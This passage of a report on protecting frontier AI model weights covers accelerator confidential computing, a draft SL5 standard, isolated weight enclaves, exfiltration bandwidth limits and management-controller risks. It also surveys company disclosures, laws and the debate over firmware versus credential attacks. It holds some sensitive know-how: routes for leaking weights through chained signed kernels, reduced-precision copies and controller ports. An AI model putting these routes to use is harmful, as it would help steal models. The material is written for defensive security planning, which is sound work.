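| Memory that the host cannot read, under the accelerator's own control | Depends on the main processor |
| Only signed programs, which cannot leak data in combination | Depends on the main processor, with no protection against combinations |
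| Protection against physical tampering | Outside NVIDIA's promises |

Blackwell GPUs rely on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to protect their memory and check the programs they run. The TEE.fail attack exploited this weakness. Under the draft, the accelerator would block the host from its memory before decrypting any weights, and encrypt everything again before restoring access. Accelerators would also verify each other without relying on the host before exchanging data.

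The rule on signed programs goes well beyond verified boot, because it covers every small program that performs a calculation on the accelerator as well as the firmware. Even so, a compromised host might copy the weights out by running signed, individually harmless programs in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defences. The accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or the company could merge many small programs into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data. The second option does not need the chip maker's cooperation, but it makes the software more complicated.

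Signature checks would not catch an attack like GPUBreach, which changed code after it had loaded. The draft also accepts firmware that the manufacturer has signed but the owner has not. An attacker with a billion dollars might well try to steal the manufacturer's key. Caliptra already shows how a chip can require both signatures.

Buyers have to request these features early, because chip designers cannot add circuits once a design has gone to the factory. If a new accelerator takes three years to reach the market, a company that wants one in early 2029 would have had to agree on its features by early 2026, about when the draft came out. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They also advise companies to write the features into purchase contracts and test a sample of the chips on delivery, for example by checking that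 they reject unsigned firmware.

### What the draft asks of networks

Under the draft, a company keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves", which contain only the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and running the model. Only reviewed and signed code can run in an enclave, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. AI models that design their own experiments must run them outside the enclave.

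Each enclave must fit in one facility and cannot connect to another enclave over a network. Large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training one model across several sites, which companies increasingly want to do as models outgrow single data centres.

The isolated network has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not run an ordinary public chatbot from it. RAND suggested serving customers at SL5 through a tamper-proof device that stores the weights and answers requests but has no function for releasing the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

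A physical limit on outgoing data is the last defence if everything else fails. RAND suggests for SL4 that no more than about 5% of the weights' size should be able to leave in a year. For a model of 1 terabyte:

- A full copy would take 1,000 GB ÷ 50 GB per year = 20 years.
- A thief could keep only 4 of the 16 bits in each weight and take only a quarter of the model. That leaves 1,000 ÷ 4 ÷ 4 = 62.5 GB, or 15 months.

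RAND warns about both shortcuts and advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its full size. With that correction, the limit falls to 5 GB a year, and the smaller copy would take 12.5 years to extract. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously hamper legitimate work. The limits suit internal research better than a popular public service, which has to send out a lot of text.

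The limit also has to cover the management network, because a management controller's 1 Gb/s port could send the same 62.5 GB in less than nine minutes. The draft limits all traffic leaving an enclave, which should include this port, but it does not name management controllers. For boot checks on components other than accelerators, it relies on a US government standard, CNSSI 1253, which requires the checks only on components that support them, so a controller without verified boot could pass.

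The draft's omission of management controllers is significant. An accelerator that meets the draft would keep its weights secret from a compromised controller, but the controller could still cut the accelerator's power or damage the server. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the availability of models as well as their secrecy, so a later version should cover these controllers. The measures in the previous section would be a good start, and most of them take weeks or months.

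### What AI companies have published

Companies' statements are easy to misread, because a design or a target can sound like something already in use. Anthropic has published all three.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a small program called a loader runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the model weights and passes them to the accelerator. A key server sends the loader the decryption key only after TPM attestation. The accelerator receives only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a protected build server has signed.

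The design would not meet the SL5 draft. Not all of Anthropic's accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so the company planned to rely on its cloud providers to protect the physical servers and the software that separates virtual machines. The post does not discuss management controllers, which the provider would normally run. Anthropic called the work an early sketch and did not say whether or when it would use the design.

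Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on October 19, 2026, reports more progress. Anthropic now signs all the text that its models exchange internally, which has revealed one rare and harmless error. It has also built a prototype that runs alongside its production models and checks that their answers come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal some tampering that boot checks miss, including changes made after the model loads.

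Anthropic has also tested how its research would work on an isolated network. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and had begun using some of the necessary controls in production. It had not given the same attention to physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

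In the same update, Anthropic added goals for data centre security and platform security, a term that usually includes firmware and boot protection. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers. The goals are part of a broad security effort, and Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of the planned improvements by July 1, 2027.

The large cloud companies have described more of what they already do. Microsoft has written about its Secure Boot checks, Google about its Titan chips, and Amazon about a security chip in its Nitro servers that stops the host from rewriting firmware. These descriptions cover servers in general, so a customer has to ask separately about accelerators and management controllers.

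In 2024, OpenAI asked the industry for GPUs that can prove their identity and integrity, and for model weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, but it was not describing its own servers. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework to recommend how well to protect models with certain dangerous abilities, but a recommended level does not show which firmware checks are in place.

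The variety of chips AI companies use makes any single security promise harder to keep. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that OpenAI has made deals for chips from Broadcom and AMD. Each has a different security design, and a thief only has to defeat the weakest one. Jang also says that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. Google's Private AI Compute service runs on TPUs with other protections, so the lack of support may matter most to outside companies that rent them.

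Apple has published unusually detailed evidence about its Private Cloud Compute servers and is now extending the service beyond its own data centres, according to Converge Digest. Attestation will matter more there, because Apple will have less direct control over who can physically access the machines.

Omissions from a company's public documents are weak evidence of poor security. Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, and other companies have the same reasons to withhold details. But without those details, customers and governments cannot tell a well-protected company from a careless one. Independent auditors could check firmware versions, attestation rules and management networks privately and publish only whether the company met a given level.

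### What the law requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. It does not mention firmware, verified boot or management controllers, so a developer can comply without discussing them. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, but it does not mention any of the three either.

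The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for these models is more specific. It recommends keeping the keys to encrypted weights in a TPM and, where appropriate, using confidential computing with attestation. Companies may choose other measures that achieve the same goals. Under the code, companies must plan for threats from insiders and from attackers outside government, which corresponds roughly to SL3.

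A law that named a particular chip feature could soon be out of date, so general wording has an advantage. A regulator could still ask companies to state which firmware they verify and who can reach their management controllers.

### Stolen passwords or compromised firmware?

Security specialists disagree about how much effort to spend on hardware and firmware security now. Some believe that thieves are more likely to use stolen passwords or insiders, and that companies should deal with those first. Others expect state attackers to target the firmware and hardware below the operating system, and argue that companies have to start early because hardware takes years to change.

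The known incidents at AI companies mostly support the first view. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked, and neither leak required an attack on firmware. In the clearer case, Meta gave its LLaMA weights to approved researchers in 2023, and someone put them online. In the other, Mistral blamed the leak on an employee of an early-access customer.

More recent incidents were similarly simple. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that a month earlier, researchers had found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files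 in an unsecured data store. None of the three incidents is known to have exposed weights, but they show that ordinary mistakes still happen at companies with large security teams.

In a talk called *Security*, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own computers and laptops, although this would probably become less common. RAND's SL2 forbids this, so any company that still allowed it would not meet even SL2, although *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are at about SL3. A thief would have little reason to attack the firmware of a guarded server if a laptop held the same weights.

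Hardware security also doesn't protect secrets that people carry in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on some valuable research methods in a brief conversation. An attacker who cannot copy a model might recruit a researcher who knows how to build one.

The second view also has evidence, mostly from outside AI companies. BlackX, iLOBleed and the attacks on AMI's login flaw (CVE-2024-54085) worked before the operating system loaded or beneath it. Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026) cites the AMI flaw as a reason for AI companies to protect firmware, although the article promotes Eclypsium's products.

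RAND also cites Operation Triangulation, in which attackers infected the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. They used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to bypass a hardware protection. This shows that some attackers study hardware closely enough to defeat its protections, and will use what they find against a well-defended target.

Such attacks are probably more common than the public record suggests. RAND warns that most advanced attackers remain undetected for years, and several national security experts told it that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of never became public. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, though none of this establishes how often these attacks happen.

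Attacks on firmware may also become easier. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to help attackers who have fewer resources, and calls for a national effort to reach SL5. Moore's use of language models to find flaws in management controllers supports this concern. Defenders can use the same tools, but they also have to install every fix.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because many attacks combine both routes. For example, an attacker who guesses a management controller's password uses a stolen login to get below the operating system. The basic protections for management controllers therefore work against criminals as well as states. Companies should adopt these first, since they are cheap and need no new chips.

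Companies also have to make their requests for new accelerators now, even if they consider firmware attacks less likely than other attacks. RAND recommends starting slow measures from the higher security levels while still completing the lower ones. Writing requirements into a chip contract takes far less staff time than redesigning a research network, so it should not delay work on password security and insider threats.

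An isolated research network is a harder choice because it needs the same engineers as everyday security. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its isolation prototype by four and a half months to work on general improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. That was reasonable given the incidents known at the time. Continuing to postpone would be a mistake, though, because a company that waits for proof of a state attack may not have time to build the network before the next one.
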